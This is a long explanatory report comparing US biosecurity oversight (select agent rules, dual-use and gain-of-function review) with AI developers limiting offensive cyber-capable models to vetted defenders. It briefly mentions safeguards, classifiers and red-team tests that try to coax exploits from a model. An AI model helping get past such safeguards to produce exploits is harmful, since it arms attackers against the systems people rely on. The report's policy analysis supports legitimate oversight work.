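# Lessons from biosecurity oversight for giving offensive-capable AI only to defenders

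## The shared problem and how to judge whether oversight worked

Biosecurity oversight is the set of rules that governments, universities and scientific journals use to control dangerous pathogens and research on them. In the United States, these rules cover who may keep certain pathogens, which experiments the government will fund and, occasionally, which results are published. AI companies have had a similar job since April 2026. Their strongest models can find and attack flaws in software, and the companies have reserved the most dangerous of those abilities for vetted defenders, meaning people or organisations that a company has approved to use a restricted model to protect systems.

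In both fields, defenders need the same thing that attackers want. A vaccine developer needs the virus, and an engineer who secures an operating system needs to know how someone could break into it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its restricted programme, the AI developer Anthropic says that the skills that make its models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them good at finding and fixing flaws. Giving such a model to everyone arms attackers, but withholding it from everyone risks what *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, calls an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get similar tools elsewhere and the organisations they attack have none.

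### The terms

Dual-use means useful both for protecting people and for harming them. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, an article about a screening tool for researchers, gives the example of yeast strains that turn sugar into opiates, which could also lead to homemade heroin.

Much of biology is dual-use in that loose sense, so US policy singled out a narrower class called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The definition came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on such research. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* gives the full wording, which covers only misuse that people can "reasonably" anticipate from current understanding. Commentators have classed the artificial synthesis of a live poliovirus, which paralysed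 and killed mice, as DURC.

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. In one experiment, which *The dual use of research ethics committees* lists beside the poliovirus work, scientists put a mouse immune gene into the mousepox virus and produced a strain that affected mice previously resistant to the virus. Since 2025 US policy has called the prohibited kind "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the DURC policies, names seven outcomes that can put an experiment in this class, including easier spread, a wider range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

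A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a US list of those that require federal registration to possess. One example is the bacterium that causes anthrax, which someone sent through the US mail in 2001.

OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained a flaw, or vulnerability, for 27 years when Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, found it. An exploit is a working method of attacking through a vulnerability, in this case crashing any machine just by connecting to it, and a patch is the correction that closes the vulnerability. The definition of a vulnerability from NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident, so the same flaw can be both a safety problem and a security problem.

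Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers and monitoring that stop an AI model from helping with misuse. A classifier is a program that can detect a request for an exploit and block the answer. Restricted access means offering a model, or some of its abilities, only to approved users. Anthropic combined the two in the expanded verification programme it announced in October 2026, which gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer of the blocking classifiers switched on.

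### Four levers

Most rules in both fields govern who may hold the dangerous material or AI model, what work they may do with it, what they may publish, or when they must stop.

Controls on possession include registering select agents and approving AI users. *Asymmetry by Design* sets out a scale for AI, from promoting access to weak capabilities, through managed access, to "deny by default", where only a few defenders are admitted. As a rule, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to use it. These controls have an obvious gap, because attackers can get capabilities without approval. They can use openly available models slightly behind the best ones, steal a restricted model, or build their own. Pathogen controls have the same gap. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, point out that many select agents occur in nature, but that some laboratories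 keep purified strains of the most dangerous ones. Laboratory security therefore still protects strains that a thief could not simply collect from nature.

Controls on work usually take the form of review. In institutional review, a committee of the university or laboratory that runs a project assesses its risks. In departmental review, the government department that would fund the project does the same. An AI model's safeguards play a comparable part, but they apply to each request, so a user may get help with one task and be refused on the next.

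Scientists choose what to submit, and journals decide what to print. Under an earlier US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), which *One Study, Two Paths* describes, a funding department could also ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw the money. The policy aimed to catch projects at the proposal stage, because it is hard to stop a manuscript spreading once it exists. Anthropic used a form of redaction for software flaws that had no patch yet. It published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

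The U.S. Government policy of 2026 requires researchers to stop a federally funded project immediately if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and to tell the funder within 24 hours. Governments can also stop a whole class of work or switch off a product, as a US order did to two AI models in June 2026.

A gap in one control can weaken another. Even if a laboratory guards its poliovirus stocks perfectly, doing so protects people less once someone has shown how to make the virus without those stocks.

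### Three kinds of effect

Any of these rules can change what people do, impose burdens, or lower risk, and people who defend or attack a rule often treat evidence of one effect as if it settled another. Suppose a laboratory puts a lock and a logbook on its freezer. The logbook shows that staff now sign in, which is a change in behaviour. The price of the lock and the time lost at the door are burdens. None of this shows whether a thief would otherwise have got in. Risk could even rise if scientists tired of the lock start keeping vials in a drawer. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* warns that efforts to manage dual-use research may limit science inappropriately, "with uncertain effects on increasing security".

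A rule has a measurable effect when someone has documented a change in behaviour, cost or risk and can reasonably credit it to the rule. A rule is a symbolic mechanism when people comply with it on paper but no one can show that it changed much.

*Policy Evaluation Metrics Framework* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) offers one method for sorting the evidence. The study was written by researchers at the National Defense University and two private firms, Gryphon Scientific and Parsons. An evaluator first lists the activities a policy requires, recommends or leaves to choice, collects data on whether people did them, and notes what helped or hindered them. The results are numerical or nearly so. The evaluator then turns to outcomes, writing down the policy's goals, separating results that should appear soon from those that take years, and looking for evidence of each. This evidence is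 mostly qualitative, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be available only to police, regulators or intelligence agencies.

They tried the method on three US policies: safety guidelines for genetic engineering, which bind institutions through their federal grants; a 1989 criminal statute against biological weapons; and a programme for developing medicines against biological threats. For the guidelines, the sample questions about activities are easy to answer from files: how many protocols the safety committee approves or rejects each year, how long a review takes, and how many projects turn out to have skipped review. The answers cover behaviour and some of the burden, but they need careful interpretation because a committee that rejects nothing may be overseeing careful scientists or may not be reading the forms.

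The policies differ in the long-term questions used to evaluate them. For the guidelines, Berger and colleagues ask whether accidental exposures and releases became less frequent after the government issued them. For the weapons statute, they ask "How many potential incidents have been prevented because of this statute?" An evaluator with good records could answer the question about accidents, but there are no records of attacks that did not happen. Berger and colleagues offer these as sample questions and do not try to answer them.

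Evaluators tend to count what they can. The US Biological Threat Reduction Program, which works with partner countries on disease surveillance and pathogen security, measures itself with 24 metrics and 170 indicators, according to *Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework*. One indicator is whether an up-to-date inventory of agents and toxins exists. Keeping an inventory is an activity, but it also matters for outcomes, because a laboratory without one may not notice that a vial is missing.

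### Why a clean record proves little

The U.S. Government policy separates biosafety, the prevention of unintentional exposure and release, from biosecurity, the prevention of theft, misuse and intentional release. Biosafety is easier to evaluate because accidents happen often enough to count, and because thieves, unlike people who cause accidents, plan around the rules and hide the result.

A rule's effect is easier to detect when the events it targets are frequent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's laboratories have 100 accidental exposures a year and a new rule halves them. Chance alone moves a count of 100 by about 10 in either direction, so a fall to 50 would stand out within a year. Now suppose pathogen thefts happen on average once in 20 years, and a rule halves that rate too. The chance of no theft in the next 20 years is 61% if the rule works and 37% if it does nothing,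 so 20 years without a theft would be unsurprising either way.

A standard calculation shows how much a run of zeros can rule out. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications at all. Applied to theft, it goes like this. Let p be the chance of a theft in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so look for the highest p that would still produce one 5% of the time:

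(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

After 20 years without a theft, the limit is 3/20, or 0.15 a year. (The exact formula gives 14%, so the approximation is close.) That record is therefore compatible with an underlying rate of about one theft every seven years. A country would need 300 years without a theft to rule out a rate higher than one a century.

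The limit is the worst case that fits the data, and the true rate may be far lower. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had recorded the catastrophic blood-vessel injury that surgeons feared most. The upper limits still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

Pooling laboratories does not fix the argument. If 200 laboratories each go 20 years without a theft, those 4,000 laboratory-years give a limit of 0.00075 thefts per laboratory per year. That sounds excellent, but the national limit for all 200 laboratories is still 0.15 thefts per year.

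All this assumes that someone would have noticed a theft. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells readers to ask of any study reporting no adverse effects how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If laboratories notice only half of all thefts, the limit after 20 years with no known thefts doubles to 0.3 a year. If they notice one in ten, it rises to 1.5.

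Relying too heavily on the limit is also risky. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision, and recommends using all the available information. For theft, that would include how hard the theft is and how many people seem to be trying. The record can't rule out a theft every seven years, but that alone is not a good reason to plan for thefts that often.

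Cyberattacks are common enough to count, unlike the serious incidents that biosecurity oversight tries to prevent. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime may cost the world around $500 billion a year, though it calls the figure hard to estimate. But it is hard to attribute a change in the number of attacks to one company's decision about one model, because attackers have other tools and defenders patch for other reasons. Serious attacks using the restricted model itself, which restricted access exists to prevent, are rare and hidden, as in biosecurity.

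### What better evidence looks like

The most direct improvement is to add a control group by comparing people under a rule with similar people outside it. US biosecurity policy accidentally creates something like one, because its ban on dangerous gain-of-function research works through federal funding. Institutions without that funding are only strongly encouraged to set up equivalent oversight. The comparison would be rough, since a private company and a university differ in more than their funding. It would also be less clear if the companies copied the rules, which is one reason to ask how many institutions that need not comply have adopted the procedures anyway, a question Berger and colleagues include in their list.

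Before-and-after counts work for things that happen often, such as exposures, publications, or the days between the discovery of a flaw and its patch. They need figures from before the rule began, which officials rarely collect. They can also mislead when the rule changes how much gets reported. A new duty to report accidents will raise the number of recorded accidents, even if laboratories become safer.

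Because the events that oversight is meant to prevent are rare, audits check compliance instead, which can be observed far more often. Under the U.S. Government policy, researchers seeking federal funds must state in writing whether their project is dangerous gain-of-function research, and an independent review body may check at random up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. By the rule of three, if auditors examine 300 randomly chosen statements and find none false, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1% are false. They could do this in one good year of auditing, whereas the same assurance about theft would take three centuries. However, the policy lets the review body decide how many answers to audit, up to the 25% limit, and sets no minimum. Audits also show only whether researchers answered honestly, so a reader still has to infer what that means for risk.

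The remaining approach is to have people try to get past the barriers. Testers can try to talk their way past a customer check, persuade a model to produce an exploit, or reach a laboratory computer that the staff believe is cut off from the outside. These tests are useful because real attempts are too rare or are hidden. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the barrier probably stops at least 95% of attempts of that kind. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes a version for software. The operator of a very capable model would keep it under tight control and use it to stage attacks on other organisations' systems, so that they learn their weaknesses without having access to the model itself.

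Such tests measure the strength of a barrier, not how many real attackers will turn up. They are also useful only to the extent that the testers resemble real attackers. Sixty failed break-ins from the street don't show whether the barrier would stop an employee with a valid badge, so a laboratory that worries about its own staff has to give some testers badges.

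## The Select Agent Program

The Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may keep dangerous pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The CDC covers agents that threaten people, and APHIS covers those that threaten animals and crops. The program began as a rule about shipping and grew after incidents that the existing rules did not cover.

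### A mail order, then the anthrax letters

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the programme to May 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris of Ohio bought freeze-dried plague bacteria by mail order from a company that supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris had trained in microbiology and had links to the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. He had no laboratory, so he faxed the company false letterhead with his home address. Staff grew suspicious only when he rang to complain about slow delivery and described the experiments he planned. Police found the three vials, unopened, in his car's glove compartment. No law stopped a private citizen from owning plague bacteria, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

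Morse worked at CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the government's response, so his account is an insider's. In April 1996 Congress told the health department to draw up a list of dangerous agents and control their movement. The resulting rules took effect a year later and required anyone who shipped or received one of 42 listed agents and toxins to register with CDC. A laboratory that already had a culture and never moved it did not have to register.

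That gap mattered in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain found in the letters. CDC could name only those that had sent or received anthrax since April 1997, and Morse thinks the list was probably incomplete.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification. It also barred certain "restricted persons" from access to select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended the registration requirement, which had covered only shipping, to possession and use, and gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over animal and plant diseases.

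The new rules put the same controls on every agent on the list, however dangerous. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) objected that a single list of more than 80 entries drew attention away from the most dangerous agents. President Obama ordered a change in 2010, and in October 2012 the two departments put the 13 agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic devastation into a stricter Tier 1. Tier 1 includes smallpox, Ebola, plague and most anthrax strains.

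Tier 1 applied to a much smaller share of agents than of laboratories. By March 2017, only 13 of 66 agents were in Tier 1, but about half of the registered laboratories (142 of 276) had permission to work with at least one of them.

### Getting and keeping permission

A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent must name a responsible official, who answers for compliance, and apply to CDC or APHIS. It must also write security and biosafety plans, train its staff and keep training records. Inspectors visit before the agency issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years. Once certified, the laboratory must have its registration amended before it changes its responsible official, its owner, its agents or what it does with them. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes this procedure in detail.

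Each person who will have access also needs an FBI check, called a security risk assessment. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the responsible official files a request in the programme's online system and gets an identifying number for the applicant from the Department of Justice. The applicant fills in a form and gives two sets of fingerprints. The official sends these to an FBI unit that handles only bioterrorism checks. The FBI checks the applicant against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases and reports to CDC or APHIS, which decides whether to grant access.

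The PATRIOT Act's categories of restricted person cover:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- fugitives and unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- anyone who has been in a mental institution by legal committal, or about whom a court has made a similar finding;
- anyone with a dishonourable discharge from the armed services;
- foreigners in the country illegally, and nationals of states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

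The government can also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. In 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 8,902 people held active assessments and the program denied access to 18.

Once the work begins, the laboratory may admit only approved people with a legitimate need. For each agent in long-term storage, it must record the strain, where it came from, which freezer it is in, who took it out and returned it, and why. The programme approves and tracks every shipment to another laboratory. Separately from its controls on possession, it requires advance approval for a few kinds of experiment.

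Laboratories holding Tier 1 agents must also put three physical barriers between the agents and an intruder, install an alarm, and know how long guards will take to respond. They must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, keep assessing them afterwards, and brief staff every year on how to spot and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

Federal Select Agent Program inspections range from one day with one or two inspectors to a couple of weeks with ten. Inspectors use checklists, read records, interview staff and walk through the rooms. Each laboratory gets at least one visit between its three-yearly renewals, and since February 2017 these visits have been unannounced. In 2024 the programme carried out 196 inspections of 230 registered institutions. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days.

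A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release, and "release" includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory. If inspections or reports reveal violations, the programme can put the institution on a corrective plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer the case for fines or criminal investigation. The Federation of American Scientists reported civil penalties from $40,000 to $1 million in two cases where laboratories broke the rules on experiments.

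Severe penalties are rare. In 2024 the programme suspended or revoked no registrations, had two institutions on corrective plans and referred one to APHIS's investigators. This may be because laboratories behave well or because the penalties are hard to use. *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a 2015 internal CDC review, at least partly supports the second explanation, calling the enforcement options "limited and difficult".

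### The insider problem

The FBI spent years investigating the 2001 anthrax letters and concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

As part of the evidence, investigators matched a mixture of mutations in the spores from the letters to a flask in Ivins's charge. In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed this laboratory work and found the match consistent with the FBI's account, but said that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as the hours Ivins had spent alone in his laboratory.

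If the FBI was right, the attacker was a scientist at a government laboratory with a legitimate need for anthrax, the kind of person the programme is meant to approve. The restricted-person rules rely on official records such as convictions and discharges, so they can exclude people who have already been in trouble but not a trusted scientist with a clean record. An AI company that approves users for a restricted model has the same problem, because it also judges people by their identity and past conduct.

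Inventories are a poor way to detect the theft of bacteria, because bacteria multiply. The National Research Council points out that a thief could take a trace of a culture, too little for anyone to notice, and grow large volumes within hours or a day, while the number of vials in the freezer stays the same. Measuring toxins makes more sense, because they can't copy themselves. The committee concluded that counting vials creates "false security." It recommended that laboratories record which agents they hold, where they are, and who has access to them, and count containers only when an agent travels between sites.

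Eight years later, inspectors were still counting vials, which many of the experts GAO consulted said took time away from safety and did little to prevent theft. Laboratory staff described inspectors checking that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another.

Another idea is the two-person rule, borrowed from nuclear weapons, under which one person works while another only watches. The directors of the major US laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest, argued that an extra observer would make accidents more likely by adding distraction and time pressure. A watcher might also miss the theft of a droplet. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought that neither the two-person rule nor video monitoring worked as laboratories then used them. The National Research Council settled on requiring people to stay in contact with a colleague who could rescue them, but only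 where a risk assessment calls for it. It justified this rule on safety grounds, and for security it preferred electronic locks that log every entry and exit.

The programme relies mainly on its Tier 1 rules on suitability and staff briefings to detect changes in a person who already has access, which a database check can't do. The Army had already set up a stricter scheme for its own laboratories, including Fort Detrick, after the anthrax investigation. It is hard to say how much these measures achieve. The programme passed 14 security-related matters to the FBI in 2024, but the number alone doesn't show whether any of them involved a dangerous employee.

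Even if registration doesn't stop an insider, it can help an investigation afterward. If someone mailed anthrax today, investigators would start with a list of the institutions registered to hold the bacterium and the people with access to it. The FBI had no such list in 2001.

### What the rules cost research

Just before the expanded rules took effect, Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the government expected the rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. The two agencies spent about $26.5 million running the programme in fiscal year 2016, or roughly $96,000 per registered laboratory.

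The best-known attempt to measure the effect on science is by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They collected the published research on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 and compared it with US funding for that research. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the select agent list. After 2002 each million dollars produced far fewer papers on anthrax and Ebola. Dividing a million dollars by the number of papers gives the cost of one paper:

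| Organism | Papers per $1m before 2002 | Papers per $1m after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella*, according to Morse | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The anthrax multiple is less precise than it looks. If the 3 is rounded, the true value could be between 2.5 and 3.5, and that alone means the increase could be from about 5 to 7 times.

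Accounts also disagree about the control, *Klebsiella*. Graber, in the *Scientific American* podcast *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, says its figures stayed the same, whereas Morse reports a fall from 26 papers to 17. If Morse is right, research was becoming more expensive even where the rules did not apply. Dividing out that general rise leaves a cost increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and only 1.5 times for Ebola.

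The surge in funding after the anthrax letters could have lowered papers per dollar even without regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field receives $1 million a year and publishes 17 papers a year, each three years after the grant that paid for it. If funding jumps to $5 million a year, the field still publishes 17 papers a year for the next three years, which is 3.4 papers per million dollars. The measure falls almost as far as it did for anthrax, with no change in regulation.

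Once the new grants produce papers, the figure in this example climbs back to 17, so delay alone cannot explain a lasting fall. A change in the kind of research funded could, because testing a vaccine in monkeys in a high-containment laboratory costs much more per paper than studying a bacterium in a dish. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment work. He also mentions that universities were making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants, but that should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too, so the comparison with them controls for it. The comparison does not control for the surge in funding, because the new biodefence money was for bioterrorism agents.

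The difference between anthrax and Ebola doesn't settle the matter either. The same security laws covered both, but they may have added less to the costs of Ebola researchers, who already worked under the tightest containment. Alternatively, anthrax may simply have attracted more of the new money because it was the agent in the letters.

Interviews give better evidence that the rules themselves slowed research and diverted its funding. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that all the researchers she spoke to complained of paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long, and that research money went on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that in 1998 she needed about a month to get clearance for a level 4 laboratory. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to get into even a level 3 laboratory for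 training, though some of that delay came from the Army's own extra requirements. Morse describes a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in 2004 and 2005, in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades.

The rules almost certainly raised the cost of research, but these data can't show by how much. The fivefold figure for anthrax overstates the effect of regulation alone.

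Dias and colleagues also looked for signs that the laws had driven scientists away or concentrated the work in a few institutions, and mostly did not find them. After 2002, more papers appeared each year, more researchers wrote them, new authors joined faster, and research networks grew to include more organisations. The surge in funding makes this result hard to interpret too, since it could have hidden damage from the rules. One negative sign was that authors entered and left the field more quickly than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that many of those who left may have been graduate students who moved on after their degrees.

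Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration between US and foreign scientists. In the paper, though, such collaboration grew for Ebola and shrank only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules apply least to that research, so either they discouraged work beyond their scope or something else caused the decline.

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections when the rules arrived because they did not want to register. Programme staff tried to find new homes for unwanted collections. Morse accepts that some losses may have happened but says that there are too few data to judge, and that some collections might have disappeared anyway for lack of funding. A lost collection could matter years later if a scientist needed an old strain for comparison. Berger (2018),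 in *Historical Case Studies for Opportunity Cost Analysis*, notes that there is no general framework for measuring the benefits lost in this way because of biosecurity policies.

Researchers wanted rules, but the existing ones worried them. Sutton (2009), in *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*, emailed 509 lead researchers on biodefence projects in 2007 and 2008, and 198 replied. Of these, 93.4% thought the government should regulate select agents. On a scale of 1 to 5, 64% rated their worry about accidentally breaking the rules and harming their careers at 3 or more, while 84% rated their worry about injury or death at work at 3 or less.

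Sutton sees this as a sign that scientists who handled some of the deadliest organisms feared the regulations more than the organisms. The contrast is probably real, but her figures exaggerate it because people who chose 3 count towards both percentages. More worried scientists may also have been more likely to reply. Still, 59% said they would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions, and Sutton's centre set one up in 2008. This anxiety can make a laboratory less safe if staff hesitate to report their mistakes.

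About a quarter of the survey's respondents called the inventory requirement "not useful at all". The background check did only somewhat better, with 16.7% picking it as the most effective of ten components, compared with the 10% each would have received in an even split.

### Live anthrax from government laboratories

The most embarrassing failures after 2003 were accidents, several of them in government laboratories. In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory sent anthrax bacteria they wrongly believed they had killed to other CDC laboratories with weaker containment. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, but nobody fell ill. The next month, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old smallpox vials in a Food and Drug Administration storeroom on its campus.

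In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories, at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over 12 years. Neither Dugway's staff nor the recipients knew the bacteria were alive. The locks, background checks and inventories that protected Dugway's anthrax from theft did not prevent these shipments.

GAO's experts thought that inspectors had made too little effort to check whether laboratory procedures worked, and some said that this may have contributed to the accidents. Programme officials replied that laboratories are responsible for validating their own procedures. APHIS officials added that Congress had set the programme up to deal with security, and that a lock on a door is much easier to check than whether someone works safely. The inspectors concentrated on what they could easily check. Revised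 rules from January 2017 address part of the problem by requiring laboratories to validate their methods of killing select agents.

The accidents also raised the question of who should inspect the regulators' own laboratories. CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the programme regulates, so each agency was partly overseeing itself. They had agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's. GAO found that APHIS led at least three inspections of Agriculture Department laboratories later that year, including one of an APHIS laboratory, and officials said they had overlooked the agreement.

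Enforcement was uneven too. According to the trade publication HSToday, GAO had earlier found that the programme referred several laboratories for enforcement after they failed to kill pathogens properly, but did not refer two 2014 cases in CDC's parent department. The programme had no consistent written criteria for deciding which cases to refer.

Defenders of housing the program within CDC and APHIS say that inspectors benefit from having the agencies' scientists nearby to explain unfamiliar techniques. Program officials also said that being within CDC helped them respond quickly to the Dugway shipments. Those are real advantages, but they do not require an agency to judge its own laboratories. Great Britain gives oversight to an independent health and safety agency.

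GAO made 11 recommendations in 2017, and both departments agreed with them. In April 2018 the Agriculture Department wrote down a direct reporting line from its select agent director to the head of APHIS, and GAO marked that recommendation implemented. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* includes a November 2018 strategic plan for the whole programme, which GAO had found it lacked. But CDC and APHIS still run the programme and own laboratories that it regulates.

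The Army's investigation of Dugway produced 35 further recommendations for the Defense Department. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports that the department had carried out 18 of them by March 2018 but had not developed a way to measure whether they worked.

### Thefts, losses and releases

No registered laboratory reported a theft between 2003, when reporting became compulsory, and GAO's audit in 2017, and none did in 2024. By the rule of three, the 14 years without a reported theft from 2003 to 2016 are consistent with up to 0.21 thefts a year, or about one every five years. This assumes that laboratories notice every theft, which the National Research Council's argument about vials gives good reason to doubt.

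Losses are rare, and reported losses usually turn out to be clerical errors. According to Morse, laboratories filed 88 reports of lost agents between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed one loss, a fungus sample that went missing in one of the period's 3,412 shipments. The FBI concluded that the sample was destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses. One sample was recovered by the laboratory, and the other eight reports were record-keeping errors.

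Reports of releases rose from 639 over those seven years, or about 91 a year, to 273 in 2024. None of the 2024 releases led to illness, death or spread among workers or outside the laboratory. Reports rose even though the number of people with access fell from more than 13,000 in 2012 to 8,902 in 2024. Safety may have declined, or staff may have become more willing to report small exposures, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

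The number of registered institutions also fell, from 276 at the end of 2016 to 230 in 2024. Having fewer sites and fewer people with access reduces the opportunities for theft, but it also means fewer people work on vaccines and treatments. The rules may have caused some of this decline, as may changes in funding or in the list of agents.

These figures cover only material the programme knows about. The programme does not cover short stretches of genetic code, since its list applies to whole viral genomes and toxin genes. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies this as a key limitation now that companies can make DNA to order. The programme also misses old samples that people have forgotten. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a government notice, reports that select agents have turned up at unregistered sites at least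 100 times since 2003. The smallpox vials found in 2014 had sat in a storage room for decades, and no inventory would have shown a loss if someone had taken one.

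## Institutional and departmental review of risky experiments

Apart from a few restricted experiments, scientists approved by the Select Agent Program can make a pathogen more dangerous, or publish a method others could misuse, without breaking the programme's rules. The US government has dealt with this mainly by reviewing individual projects, ideally before they start.

### How review became the main tool

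Secrecy, the obvious alternative to review, suited university biology poorly. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded basic research stay unrestricted wherever possible, and that the government classify research if national security required control. He set no rules for anything between open and classified, and later administrations kept the policy. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the government can classify only information it owns, produces or controls, with narrow exceptions for nuclear weapons and patents. It can, however, attach conditions to its grants.

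In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed requiring approval for seven kinds of experiment, such as making an infectious agent more lethal or making vaccines useless against it. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the Online Ethics Center's summary of the committee's report (usually called the Fink report), explains that approval would come from the institutional biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 US institutions. This would avoid a new bureaucracy, but it would require committees whose job was to prevent accidents to consider deliberate misuse as well. Fink's committee also warned that US oversight would "afford little protection if it is not adopted internationally".

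The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005, as the Fink report had recommended. Biosafety committees were to send the board their hardest cases, and a university whose committee had rejected a project could ask the board for a second opinion. In 2007 the board proposed limiting special oversight to "dual use research of concern".

The government adopted a DURC policy only in March 2012, during a dispute over whether two journals should publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, his Senate testimony as director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), Fauci (2012) explained how the work had come to NSABB's attention. NIAID had funded both laboratories, and inspectors had found over several visits that they followed recommended safety and security practices. NIAID staff flagged the experiments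 as possible DURC only when they learned of the results in the finished manuscripts. The new policy was meant to find such projects earlier. A month after it was adopted, a new charter ended NSABB's role in reviewing specific experiments, so local committees lost their source of outside advice on hard cases.

The 2012 policy told funding agencies to search their research for DURC. A companion policy, which the White House published in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), gave universities and other institutions the same job. Both cover 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox and the most dangerous bird flu viruses, and seven kinds of experiment, which:

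- make the agent or toxin more harmful;
- disrupt immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- help it resist drugs or evade detection;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- change the range of hosts it can infect;
- make a population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an extinct or eradicated agent that is on the list.

A project must involve a listed agent and one of these effects, and it must also meet the definition of DURC.

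### One project, step by step

Suppose a microbiologist at a US university wants a federal grant to find out which genetic changes make plague bacteria resistant to a common antibiotic, so that hospitals can recognise resistant strains. Under the 2014 policy, she would go through the steps in NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), a guide for institutions.

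A researcher must tell her university's review committee as soon as her work involves one of the 15 agents the policy covers, and say whether she expects any of the seven effects it lists. Plague is one of the agents and drug resistance is one of the effects, but the policy would not apply if she used a weakened strain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks more of its own scientists. Under its *Dual-Use Screening Survey* (2021), they answer questions about misuse whenever they register biological research, whatever the agent.

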